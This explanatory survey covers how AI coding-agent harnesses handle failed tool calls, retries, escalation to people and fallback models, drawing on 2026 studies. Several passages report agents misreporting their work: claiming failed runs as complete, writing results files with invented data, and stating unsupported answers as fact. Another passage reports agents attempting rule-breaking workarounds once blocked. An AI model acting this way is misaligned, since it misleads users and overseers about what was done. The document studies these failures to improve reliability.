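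The researchers' repair tool, INTACT, sends the command by a route that the faulty step cannot alter. For Claude Code's Bash tool, it saves the command in a file and has the shell read that file. For some PowerShell paths, it encodes the command and adjusts the quotes. If no safe route exists, it rejects the call and reports what it did not run. It does this for multi-line commands in the Windows program cmd.exe, which stops reading at the first line break.

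The researchers tested the repair on pairs of tasks that differed in one piece of text. In 173 pairs, the agent completed the harmless version but failed the other, where the path had changed a tool call. When the researchers replayed the model's recorded actions with the path repaired, 137 of the 173 passed (79.2%). None of 187 failures without a changed call passed, which supports the conclusion that the repair fixed only the path.

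Fixing one fault can reveal another. On a path that changed commands at two points, fixing only the first recovered 31 failures and fixing only the second recovered none, but fixing both recovered 69. In the developers' everyday work, a version for Claude Code rerouted 3,577 calls, including all 227 that would otherwise have changed, and added about 4 milliseconds to each. Telling the model how its command had changed did not significantly improve its results, so the harness has to make the repair.

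### Exit codes, timeouts and missing results

When a program finishes, it returns an exit code, which is normally 0 for success and another number for failure. This code can be misleading. The search program `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, even if the agent ran it to confirm that some text was absent. A failed test run can return 0 if the agent pipes its output through another command to shorten it, because by default the shell reports the exit code of the last command in the pipeline.

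A command that never ends returns no exit code, so harnesses usually set a time limit. But a timeout doesn't always mean failure. For example, `python app.py` starts the temperature app and runs until someone stops it, so a harness that waits for it to finish will eventually report a timeout even though the app works. The agent can avoid this by starting the app in the background and sending it a request to check that it works.

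A tool call's result can also be lost before it reaches the agent. Podivilov and colleagues found a fault in their own harness that occurred when it ran several tool calls at once. The fault crashed one run but was barely visible in the agent's final answer. They found it by comparing the run's trajectory and the reason the run ended with those of an earlier version.

An agent can detect some failures only by checking the files. Yang and colleagues tested servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents. When asked to write a file named `a:b` on Windows, a file server put the text in a hidden stream attached to the file `a` and reported success. An agent that listed the folder afterward would have seen that the new file was missing.

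### Checking a call before it runs

A harness can also check the files before it runs a command. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo et al., 2026) studied calls that could not work because they relied on something that did not exist, such as a file, package or function. In 4,398 trajectories from SWE-agent, an open harness, it confirmed 9,595 such calls among 120,801 (7.9%). At least one occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. About 43% of these calls involved files and folders, and 42% involved Python packages and their contents.

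Their tool, StateMirror, turns a proposed action into a list of conditions and checks them without running the action. If *φ*(*a*) is the set of conditions that action *a* needs, and *ψ*(*p*, *s*) is the result of checking condition *p* in the current state *s* of the project, the set of violated conditions is

$$H(a,s) = \{\,p \in \phi(a) : \psi(p,s) = \text{false}\,\}.$$

StateMirror reports a fault if this set is not empty.

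In one example, the agent's script contains the line `from dvc import DVC`. StateMirror parses the script and derives two conditions, that the package `dvc` exists and that it provides something called `DVC`. It finds the package but not the name, so it warns the agent before Python produces an error. For a command that reads a file, StateMirror checks that the file exists, and for one that creates a file, it checks the folder. If it can't determine a condition or check it reliably, it lets the action through.

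In a test on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four agents, StateMirror flagged 1,011 of the 1,401 faulty actions and 64 of the others, which gives a precision of 0.940 and a recall of 0.722. The median check took 1.5 milliseconds. The best of three language models that judged the same actions flagged 749 of the faulty actions and 330 of the others, and took a median of 17.7 seconds.

More than half of the actions in this test were faulty, compared with about 8% in the earlier study. A tool's precision normally falls when faults are rarer, because there are more sound actions to flag by mistake. StateMirror's precision stayed high in live runs, where the tool issued 50 warnings over 3,829 actions and 46 of the flagged actions failed immediately.

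StateMirror missed 390 faulty actions, 288 of which depended on conditions it failed to extract from the code, the command or a file, such as command-line options and values passed to library functions. It did worse on faulty calls from successful runs, finding only 53.2%. Many of these calls involved temporary files or attributes of objects that exist only while a program is running. Following a script's imports two levels deeper found eight more faulty actions but added 11 false alarms. StateMirror works only with Python, although the researchers expect the approach to extend to other languages.

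Blocking faulty calls saved time but did not increase the number of completed tasks. The researchers replayed 79 runs with the model Qwen3.8 up to the first warning in each, then let the agent continue with StateMirror blocking faulty actions. The average time fell by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%. The agent completed 48 of the 79 tasks, the same number as without blocking.

### Valid calls that do the wrong thing

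An agent that means to delete an old test file might delete `app.py` instead. The file exists, the command matches the schema and reaches the program unchanged, and the exit code is 0. StateMirror would report no violated condition, because it checks whether an action can run, not whether the user would want it.

Srivastava and colleagues describe a less obvious failure in a banking assistant that Claude Opus 4.8 had built. The assistant transferred a customer to a human employee, and the transfer tool ran successfully. But the assistant gave the reason only as free text and left out the required category. The tool set the category to "other" instead of reporting an error, so the bank's records did not show that the customer was asking about a suspicious message.

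In one test by Yang and colleagues, 13 models had to save a change in the version-control program Git with a message that contained quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command, but the path altered it, and only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent wrongly reported that it had finished the task.

On their wider benchmark, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs (70.1%) as complete. The share may be very different in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks containing text that a path might alter and tested four models that were far from the strongest of 2026. For the Git task, a harness could catch the error by comparing the saved message with the text the user requested.

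## What agents do after a tool call fails

When a tool call returns an error, the model has to choose its next action, and the right choice depends on the cause. The agent building the temperature app could meet five kinds of problem:

| Response | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | The fault is temporary and repeating the call does no harm | The download server is overloaded while pip fetches Flask |
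| Correct the call | The error shows what to change | The model wrote `pip install falsk` |
| Use another tool | The tool is broken but another can do the same job | The `pip` command is missing, but `python -m pip` works |
| Carry on with what is left | The problem blocks only part of the task | The agent can edit `app.py` but can't run the tests |
| Stop and ask a person | Nothing within the agent's permissions can fix the problem | Only an administrator can make the folder writable |

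Models often respond to a failed tool call in the wrong way. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,106 tasks whose tools had faults such as timeouts, renamed fields and conflicting results. Every task remained solvable, but the best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved only 51.3%. After the first failed call, the models called the same tool again 44% to 76% of the time and stopped less than 12% of the time. Models that retried more did not consistently score higher or lower, because retrying fixes only some faults.

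The researchers then gave five models a second chance at tasks they had failed, using a sample of 200. Ten extra rounds of interaction raised the success rate by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short description of the fault raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53.5% with the extra rounds and 77.5% with the description. The models could often recover once they knew what was wrong, so their main weakness was diagnosis. However, the experiment used artificial tools rather than a coding environment.

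### Retries, backoff and circuit breakers

A harness can handle many temporary faults without involving the model. It usually retries with exponential backoff, doubling the wait before each retry (for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds) to give an overloaded server time to recover. Harnesses often add jitter, a small random change to each wait, so that agents that failed at the same moment don't all retry at once.

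Suppose a temporary fault has a 50% chance of clearing before each retry. Up to three retries will then succeed 87.5% of the time. If the error is permanent, such as a missing password, no number of retries will help. The agent may not know which kind of fault it has met, but each failed retry makes a permanent one more likely. If half of all faults are temporary, the chance that a fault is temporary after three failed retries is

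$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5^3}{0.5 \times 0.5^3 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{9},$$

and a fourth retry has about a 6% chance of success. When the model makes the retries itself, each one also uses up a turn and adds another copy of the error to the conversation.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected temporary and permanent faults into 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests. The four agents they tested gave the right answer in 60% of runs with a timeout that cleared on half of all retries, but in only 6.6% of runs where the operating system denied access to a file. When faults were permanent, agents that repeated the same failing call three or more times gave the right answer 10.9% of the time, against 45.1% for those that repeated it at most once. Part of this gap probably comes from the faults themselves, because agents retried more often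 when they faced a flat refusal.

When a tool returned only part of the data, agents ended 38.3% of runs by stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, compared with 15.3% when the system denied access to a file.

Tests with random faults can hide an agent's poor judgment about when to retry. As *Bench2Robust* (2026) points out, an agent that retries every failed call looks robust if the fault happens to clear on the next call.

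A circuit breaker stops an agent from calling a tool that keeps failing. *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the idea under the name "automatic cutoff". In its example settings, the breaker blocks a tool when half the calls in a 60-second window fail or five in a row time out. Further calls fail immediately instead of waiting for a timeout. After 30 seconds, the breaker tries the tool again and unblocks it if it works. AWS also recommends separate retry rules for each tool and a list of alternatives that ends with a person.

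Retrying a tool call can be unsafe even when the fault is temporary. If a command that adds a record to a database times out, the database may already have saved the record, and a retry would create a duplicate. The harness or the agent should check whether the original command worked before retrying it.

### Successful runs contain errors too

A run with many tool errors can still succeed. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents a terminal and asked them to do office work, such as filing incident reports, on three business platforms. On one platform, ServiceNow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.6% of 330 tasks. Errors made up a similar share of its tool calls in the tasks it completed and the tasks it failed.

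One agent in the study had to order an iPad. It sent badly quoted data and made requests to addresses that didn't exist. It recovered by saving the data in a file and trying other addresses, and the order went through.

A harness that ended every run after a fixed number of errors would stop many runs that were about to succeed. A lack of progress is a better warning sign than the number of errors. Failed tasks were more likely than successful ones to end after almost no tool calls or to continue past 30, which suggests that some agents gave up early and others got stuck in a loop.

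Errors may still be harmful. An error rate counts a trivial typing mistake the same as a refusal that makes the task impossible, and this one comes from only one model on one platform. Shan and colleagues found calls that could not work in a larger share of failed runs than of successful ones. Their figures count runs rather than calls, and a longer run has more chances to contain such a call, so both findings can be true.

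Bechard and colleagues also checked whether repeated requests created duplicates. Across all platforms and models, the terminal agents sent two or more changes to the same address in 61.8% of tasks, but the platforms rejected 31% of all attempted changes. On 200 tasks that each asked for one new record, the agents created a duplicate only twice. The automatic check counted one of the two as a success.

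### How the error reaches the model

The way a harness reports an error could affect what the model does next, and therefore whether the agent recovers. Most harnesses return the error in place of the tool's result. With Anthropic's models, the harness adds the label `is_error` to the result, and AWS's *Reporting an error* describes a similar label for Amazon's Nova models. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will retry an invalid request two or three times with corrections before apologizing to the user.

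The Model Context Protocol divides errors into tool errors and protocol errors. The protocol's *Errors* explains that the model can read a tool error and recover from it, but never receives a protocol error. For example, a model that tries to book a flight for a past date needs the error details to choose a new date. A revision of the protocol therefore moved invalid arguments from protocol errors to tool errors.

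Some harnesses and toolkits do more than pass on the error message. In Claude Code, a user can set up a script that adds information after a failed call. Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool call up to three times with advice to the model. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), Woo, Conde and Reviriego surveyed such features in October 2026 and found no controlled test of whether they work.

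They ran their own tests on 13 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They varied four things:

- whether the error stayed in the tool result or appeared in a note in the user's part of the conversation;
- whether it came with a sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed";
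- whether the failed call and its result stayed in the conversation;
- whether the note started a new user turn.

When a temporary error was reported in the usual way, five of the first six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. Qwen3-8B never did. Adding guidance to the tool result raised its retry rate to only 8%, but replacing the failed call and its result with a note containing the same guidance raised the rate to 100%.

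However, replacing the failed call made some models worse at stopping. After an error it couldn't fix, Qwen2.5-7B always stopped when the error was delivered in the usual way, but only 30% of the time when a note without guidance replaced the failed call. Llama-3.1-8B didn't stop even when the note included "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers kept the failed call and added a new user message after it.

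The same problem appeared in a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. It stopped after 95% of unfixable errors with the usual delivery, but after only 2% when a note replaced the failed call and 100% when the note followed the call in a new turn. Excluding these two Llama models, the two kinds of note did about equally well on average. In real sessions of the coding agent Qwen Code with injected errors, a note in a new turn raised the share of correct next actions by 34 percentage points over the usual delivery for each of the two models tested.

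They then built this form of note into model-serving software, which had to identify errors from their labels and text. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures from *When Tools Fail* (2026), the software raised success on visible errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. The software gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors and none for most of the others. A program with access to the exact fault did 17 to 19 points better. Because a harness runs the tool, it often has information that the error text omits, and it can pass that information to the model.

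In a small test with Qwen Code, a data service refused the agent access. With the notes switched on, the agent reported the problem after a single request in all 12 runs. Without them, it reported the problem in seven of 12 runs and wrote a results file with invented data in the other five.

Models in these experiments receive guidance on what to do, so the results measure how well they follow advice rather than how well they diagnose errors. The largest commercial models may need less help.

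### When only a person can help

Sometimes the agent cannot solve the problem. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the ImpasseBench benchmark to test whether coding agents recognize this and act on it. The researchers took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and added 12 blockers, one at a time.

| Group | Blockers | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barriers | Read-only file system; no space to write; unreadable source code; source code the agent can't change; missing dependency; work environment lost early | Try reasonable fixes, then report what help is needed |
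| Limits on testing | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; work environment lost after an edit | Save useful edits and say that they are unverified |
| Temporary faults | One failed Git call; two failed calls to the work environment | Retry and continue |
| Mismatched task | The reported bug is already absent | Check, then report the mismatch |

Eight models attempted the tasks in runs of up to 80 steps, producing 19,371 trajectories. Each model worked both with and without `escalate_to_human`, a tool that ends the run and asks a person for help. Without this tool, an agent could still end a run honestly by submitting its work as unverified.

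For each blocker, the researchers defined how much evidence an agent needs before it should ask for help. If the system refuses an edit, the agent still has to try changing the file's permissions, and it has enough evidence if the system refuses that too. When the work environment stops responding, the agent needs three failures in a row, because the temporary version of this fault clears after two. An agent that meets these thresholds can reasonably stop trying, although a fix may still exist.

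Without the extra tool, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs with a persistent barrier, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and in 33.5% of runs they continued until they had used up their budget.

The escalation tool, together with instructions on when to use it, reduced that average to 17.5 calls and cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The starting figure is slightly higher here because this comparison includes only pairs of runs in which the agent gathered enough evidence both times. The next table shows the results by model for all runs with persistent barriers.

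| Model | Reached the limit without the tool | Reached the limit with the tool | Asked for help with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
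| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% |

Weaker models were not necessarily more likely to reach the step limit. On the same tasks without blockers, Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired 67.6% of the bugs and Qwen3-Coder 30B only 43.1%, but the Qwen model almost never ran out of steps. Both Qwen models tended to submit unverified work and disclose that it was unverified, which the researchers also accepted as a proper ending. They often ignored the escalation tool, and having it barely changed how long Qwen3-Coder 30B kept working.

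The tool helped less with other blockers. When the tests were unreadable, agents ended the run properly only 12.1% of the time without the tool and 14.8% with it. When the reported bug was absent, the figures were 10.7% and 11.5%. In both cases the agent mainly had to describe the situation accurately, and being able to ask for help did little to improve that.

Some agents also tried workarounds that broke the rules, always after they had enough evidence to stop. The tool reduced the share of runs with such attempts from 3.89% to 0.68%.

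### Asking too early and asking badly

A tool that makes it easy to ask for help can also make an agent give up too soon. In ten runs with the tool, the agent asked for help although the work environment would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi K2.5, and none delivered any code. Terra's success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, but the nine early requests explain at most 4.4 points of that drop. A harness could prevent some of these requests by retrying the call itself before letting the agent hand over the task.

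The harness can remind models that rarely ask for help to do so. When one such monitor detects signs of a persistent blocker in the tool results, it prompts the model to review what work remains possible and offers a partly completed request for help. In tests with Qwen3-Coder 30B on 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a script removed the blocker whenever the agent made a valid request. The monitor raised the share of blocked runs with a valid request from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share that ended in a successful repair from 7.6% to 21.8%. The success rate on tasks without a blocker stayed about the same.

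A request for help is most useful if the recipient can act on it without reading the whole trajectory. GPT-5.6 Terra judged 3,149 of the requests and found that 74.1% contained enough information for that. It rated its own requests highest, at 92.1%, although it couldn't see which model had written them. Almost all the requests explained what was blocking the agent and what help it needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had changed, tested or left unfinished. The researchers recommend that the request form ask for these details explicitly.

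## Switching to a fallback model

An agent can recover from a failed tool call only if its model is still responding. When the endpoint is overloaded or the connection drops, the model can't choose a next step, so the harness has to act. It usually retries the request and, if that fails, may send it to a fallback model.

### From a failed request to a second model

Suppose the agent building the temperature app runs on Claude Opus in Claude Code, and the user has listed Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku as fallbacks. Opus becomes overloaded just before the agent writes its test. Anthropic's *Model configuration* and the company's guide to Claude Code errors describe what happens next:

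1. The harness sends the conversation to Opus and gets back error 529, which means that the service has no spare capacity.
2. The harness retries with growing waits. Anthropic allows up to ten retries before Claude Code reports an error.
3. If Opus remains unavailable, the harness sends the request to Sonnet and shows the user a notice. If Sonnet is unavailable too, it tries Haiku. A chain can hold at most three models.
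4. Sonnet receives the conversation so far, including the task, the code in `app.py` and the results of earlier tool calls.
5. Sonnet continues until the end of the turn. The user's next message goes to Opus first.

A turn here covers everything the agent does in response to one user message. Someone who runs an agent overnight may send only one message, so a short overload early in the evening could result in Sonnet doing most of the work.

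Other harnesses follow similar steps but switch models after different errors. The table compares Claude Code with three open-source programs: OpenHands, a platform for coding agents; Hermes, a general-purpose agent documented in Nous Research's *Fallback Providers*; and Agno, a toolkit for building agents, documented in its *Fallback Models*.

| Problem | Claude Code | OpenHands | Hermes | Agno |
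|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Doesn't switch | Switches | Switches after retries | Switches |
| Overload or server error | Switches | Switches if temporary | Switches after retries | Switches |
| Lost connection | Doesn't switch | Switches | Switches | Switches |
| Rejected login or key | Doesn't switch | Doesn't switch | Switches at once | Doesn't switch |
| First model returns | At the next user message | At the next request | At the next user message, or when a known rate limit ends | After the current response |

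The harnesses handle rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use in a given period, differently. Claude Code waits instead of switching models, possibly because its fallbacks are often other Claude models on the same account, and the limit may apply to them too. Hermes can switch to another company's model, which has its own limit. During an overload, switching to another Claude model may help because Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model, so Sonnet may be available when Opus isn't.

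Hermes also switches immediately when a provider rejects the user's key, since retrying won't make the key valid. Agno keeps a separate list of fallback models for conversations that have grown too long, so that a model with a larger limit can take over. Claude Code never switches for that reason and shortens the conversation instead.

A connection can fail halfway through an answer. If the model has already completed a tool call, resending the request could run the same command twice. Claude Code therefore keeps the completed call, runs it and continues from its result.

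Claude Code doesn't check the fallback chain at startup. A user who lists a model that no longer exists may find out only during an outage, when the harness skips it.

### Fallback after a refusal

Anthropic's newer models run with safety classifiers, which check for dangerous content and can block a request. They most often flag cybersecurity and biology. Claude Code can then rerun the request on another Claude model, which depends on the topic:

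| Model that refused | Cybersecurity request goes to | Biology request goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 | No fallback |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

After a refusal, the session stays on the fallback model until the user switches back. The effort setting also carries over. If Opus 5.5 refuses a request at its default medium effort, Opus 4.8 takes over at medium, although it normally starts at high. A user who notices that the agent has become less capable may be seeing the effects of both the model change and the lower effort setting.

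The first request of a session includes the project's instructions and Git status, so a repository for a security tool can trigger a switch to the fallback model before the user has asked for anything unusual. Users can choose to approve each switch themselves, but that setting is a poor fit for unattended work, because a flagged request ends the turn with a refusal when nobody can see the approval prompt.

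Refusals can also distort test results. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that in Inspect, the institute's evaluation program, a refusal can arrive as a normal response instead of an error. The run then usually scores zero, as if the model had tried and failed. Evaluators can make Inspect report refusals as errors, or let Anthropic's service pass the request to a permitted fallback model. The service may then send later requests straight to the fallback, so a score reported for Fable 5 can come partly from Opus 4.8. Inspect records which model produced each response.

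Hermes shows a refusal to the user and doesn't retry the request. In Claude Code, an organization can also set up its own policy check. If that check denies a request, Claude Code doesn't try another model, because the objection is to the request itself.

### How much a second model improves availability

Suppose 0.5% of calls get no answer, even after retries, and each call fails independently of the others. The chance that a run of 200 calls meets at least one such failure is

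$$1-(1-0.005)^{200} \approx 63\%.$$

Now add a fallback that fails just as often, for unrelated reasons. Both models fail on only 0.005², or 0.0025%, of calls, and the chance that a run meets a double failure is

$$1-(1-0.005^2)^{200} \approx 0.5\%.$$

The fallback appears to prevent more than 99% of interrupted runs, but the two models often depend on the same infrastructure. Opus and Sonnet may run in the same data center, and models from two companies may both reach the user through OpenRouter. If the user's own internet connection fails, no hosted model will answer.

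A badly formed request can also fail whichever model it is sent to. In the flight-delay study, the gateway rejected Codex's requests, so switching to a second model behind the same gateway would probably not have helped.

Let *q* be the failure rate of each model and *β* the share of failures that affect both at once. The chance that a call gets no answer from either is then approximately

$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2.$$

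With *q* at 0.5% and *β* at 20%, this comes to about 0.1% of calls. A run of 200 calls then has an 18.4% chance of a double failure, compared with 0.5% if the models failed independently. Adding a third model that shares the same faults only lowers the figure to 18.1%. A fallback from another company that doesn't use the same gateway would help more because it would reduce *β*.

These rates are illustrative, and real failures tend to come in bursts. A ten-minute outage can block every call an agent makes during it. At the same failure rate, bursts affect fewer than 63% of runs, but retrying is less likely to save the runs they do affect.

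### What a switch costs

Providers charge less for text they have stored from earlier requests, but this stored text, or prompt cache, belongs to one model. A fallback model therefore has to process the whole conversation at full price. Nous Research puts the usual discount at about 75% to 90%. At a 90% discount, the fallback's first reading of the conversation costs ten times as much as a cached reading by the first model, assuming both models have the same prices. Returning to the first model means paying full price again if its cache has expired. A long session that keeps switching between models can therefore cost far more than one that stays with a single model.

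The fallback model may also copy the form of earlier tool calls in the conversation, as Kimi K2 did on vLLM. Another model made those calls, so their form may not suit the fallback's endpoint.

Some of the first model's reasoning may not reach the fallback, because commercial services often withhold it or return it in a form that other companies' models can't use. For example, the fallback can see that the first model chose Flask, but not why it rejected the built-in web server. The March bug in Claude Code had a similar effect because it deleted the model's older reasoning.

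After a switch, it can be hard to tell which model wrote what. OpenHands names the model in each usage record, and Agno can run a function that records a successful switch. But if Agno is streaming text and one fallback fails partway through, the final response can combine text from that fallback and the next. Anyone comparing agents should keep records of which models were used, because a run that switched models does not measure how an agent performs with a single model.

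### When another model finishes the work

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on changing models mid-run. It tested two pairs of models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One pair was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.7, and the other was GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of runs the weaker model started and the stronger one finished, and in the other set the order was reversed.

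The researchers fixed seven switch points in advance, between the 5th and 50th percentiles of the number of steps the first model normally took. The second model always inherited the edited files. It also received the full history, a summary written by either model, or only a message saying that another agent had worked on the task. Including the runs in which each model worked alone, there were 58,000 runs in total.

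The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the switch points. It includes only tasks the first model had not finished before the switch, so the figures for a model working alone differ between columns.

| Condition | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |
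| Switch with full history | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Switch with first model's summary | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Switch with second model's summary | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| Switch with files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

The last two columns most closely resemble an outage in which a weaker fallback takes over from a strong model. With the full history, Haiku solved 65.6% of the tasks, about halfway between its own result and Opus's. Luna solved 81.0%, much closer to Sol's result. Both did worse with only the files, so a weaker fallback benefits from having the stronger model's history.

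This evidence about fallbacks is indirect because the researchers replaced a model that was working normally and never switched back to it. In a real outage, the switch could happen at any point, and the first model might be available again for the user's next message.

The result is more relevant to planned switches, such as Claude Code's `opusplan` setting, which uses Opus to plan and Sonnet to carry out the plan. Ganz and colleagues tested other models and switched at fixed points rather than after a plan, but their figures suggest that a weaker model can build well on work that a stronger model has started.

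The first two columns show the results when a user switches to a stronger model midway. With the full history, switching from Haiku to Opus closed only 47% of the gap between the two models, and switching from Luna to Sol closed 36%. Removing the history raised these figures to 64% and 84%. The weaker model's mistakes may mislead the stronger one.

For the Claude models, switching from Haiku to Opus with the full history solved 69.2% of the tasks at an average cost of $1.61 per task. Restarting with Opus would have solved 79.2% at $0.90 per task, including the cost of Haiku's abandoned work. The researchers calculated the restart figures from their separate Haiku and Opus runs. For the GPT models, restarting also solved more tasks but cost more than switching, at $0.51 against $0.36.

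The coding results come from one run per task in each setup, and all the tasks came from one benchmark. In a separate web research test, Sol recovered 96% of the quality gap when given Luna's full history. Search results remain useful whichever model found them, but a mistaken theory about a bug can mislead the next model.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) studied switches between models of more similar strength. They interrupted Qwen3.6-27B at 181 points in 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, for example after its first edit or first test result. Gemma 4 31B, Devstral Small 2 or another run of Qwen3.6-27B then took over. Each received either the files alone or the files with some record of the earlier work.

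With the full record, the second agent needed 57% to 59% fewer actions and tool results (median) than with the files alone. It also solved more tasks, with gains of 6.1 points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. Short notes also reduced the number of actions and tool results, but by less. Without any record, the second agent often had to repeat tests and work out why the files had changed.

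A harness that switches because of an outage should therefore pass the history to the fallback model if that model is weaker than the original or about as strong. A user who switches because a weak model is struggling may get better results by giving a stronger model only the files, or by starting again.

### A wrong answer triggers no fallback

An error-triggered fallback starts only when the model fails to answer, so it does not catch wrong answers. When the agent left Flask out of the temperature app's dependency list, the model had still answered every request, so Claude Code would not have tried a fallback model, however many the user had listed.

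Some harnesses also switch models for reasons other than error codes. Hermes switches if the endpoint repeatedly returns empty or malformed responses. It also detects one gateway message, "Connect timeout, please try again later.", which can arrive marked as a successful answer. In Pydantic's agent toolkit, a developer can supply a function that examines each response and determines whether to try another model. Such a function could reject code that doesn't parse, but it would detect a missing dependency only if someone had written a check for it.

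Switching to a fallback model cannot by itself repair a broken build. If an outage triggered the switch, the second model would start with the same faulty files and might not fix them. To switch models because the work is going badly, the harness needs evidence about the work, such as a failed test or a lack of progress.

### Escalating after failed tests

*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fallback from a small model to a larger one. The small model tries every task first. If it fails the tests, runs out of time or submits nothing usable, the larger model starts the task from the beginning. The simulation uses separate runs of GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) and GLM-4.7 (355 billion) on SWE-bench Verified, where 466 of the 500 tasks had complete records for both models.

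The combination solved 73.4% of the tasks, compared with 71.2% for GLM-4.7 alone. It used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour), but the average time per task roughly doubled, from 41.6 to 84.5 minutes. That delay matters less to someone who leaves the agent to work overnight.

The gain in solved tasks is weaker evidence for escalation than it appears. The simulation used the benchmark's own grading tests to decide when to escalate, so it counted every task that either model had solved and could not have done worse than GLM-4.7 alone. The 2.2-point gain is only about ten tasks, and a second attempt by GLM-4.7 might have solved as many more. The researchers ran each model once and caution that chance could explain part of the gain.

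A user with incomplete tests would get less from this arrangement, because a wrong program that passes never reaches the larger model.

Changing how a model works on a task can help as much as changing the model. In *Escalate on Failure*, Hudes (2026) gave Qwen3.8-Flash-Next repeated attempts at 225 programming exercises, showing it the failed test output after each attempt. Without extended reasoning, the model solved 198 exercises within four attempts, and six more attempts in the same mode raised the total only to 205.

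Switching the same model to reasoning mode after four quick attempts worked better. With up to four attempts in that mode, it solved 215 to 217 exercises in each of three runs. When Hudes also cleared the conversation at the switch, it solved 222 in one run and 219 in another. A version that used a second model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for the last two attempts solved 219 in both runs. The second model solved only two exercises in one run and five in the other.

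Hudes describes the results as preliminary. The baseline of ten quick attempts ran only once, and Hudes used the same exercises to choose when to switch. Runs with identical settings also differed by a few exercises, so it's unclear from the data whether the second model helped slightly. All attempts received results from the tests that determined the final score.

Switching to a stronger model is not always the best response to a failed test. *CodeRescue* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave about 27,300 programming problems to the inexpensive GPT-5.4-nano. When its code failed, the researchers tried three responses: asking it to repair the code, asking it to start again with a new plan, and passing the problem to the stronger GPT-5.4. They also trained a small model to choose among the three based on the problem, its difficulty and source, and the error.

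The table shows the results for 360 failures kept aside for testing.

| Response to the failure | Solved | Average cost in cents |
|---|---|---|
| Repair with GPT-5.4-nano | 27.5% | 0.12 |
| New plan with GPT-5.4-nano | 45.3% | 0.16 |
| Pass to GPT-5.4 | 68.6% | 0.72 |
| Let the trained model choose | 81.7% | 0.55 |

The researchers calculated these percentages using only failures that at least one of the responses could fix. GPT-5.4-nano solved about half of all the problems at the first attempt, and about 30% remained unsolved whatever the response, which leaves roughly 20% that could be recovered. Passing every failure to GPT-5.4 would therefore have fixed only a little over a quarter of all failures.

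Among the recoverable failures, 45% needed the stronger model, either model could fix 27%, and only another attempt by the cheap model could fix the remaining 28%. The trained model did well because it could often tell these cases apart. General-purpose models without this training chose poorly. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose a successful response in 45.3% of cases, no better than always asking GPT-5.4-nano for a new plan. He and colleagues studied one decision after one failure on mostly short programming problems, so the figures may not apply to an agent that has worked on a large project for hours.

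### Escalating before the work fails

Waiting for a failed test can waste time if the first model was never likely to succeed. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) lets a cheap model work for three turns, each consisting of one action and its result. A small trained model then reads the record and estimates how likely the cheap model is to solve the task. If the estimate is too low, a stronger model starts again from the original request. The researchers chose a restart because earlier work had shown that a model given another model's reasoning can repeat its mistakes.

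An agent's early turns can show how much work a task needs when the request doesn't make this clear. "Fix the temperature conversion" might require changing one number or rewriting several files, and the agent may find out which by listing the folder and running a test.

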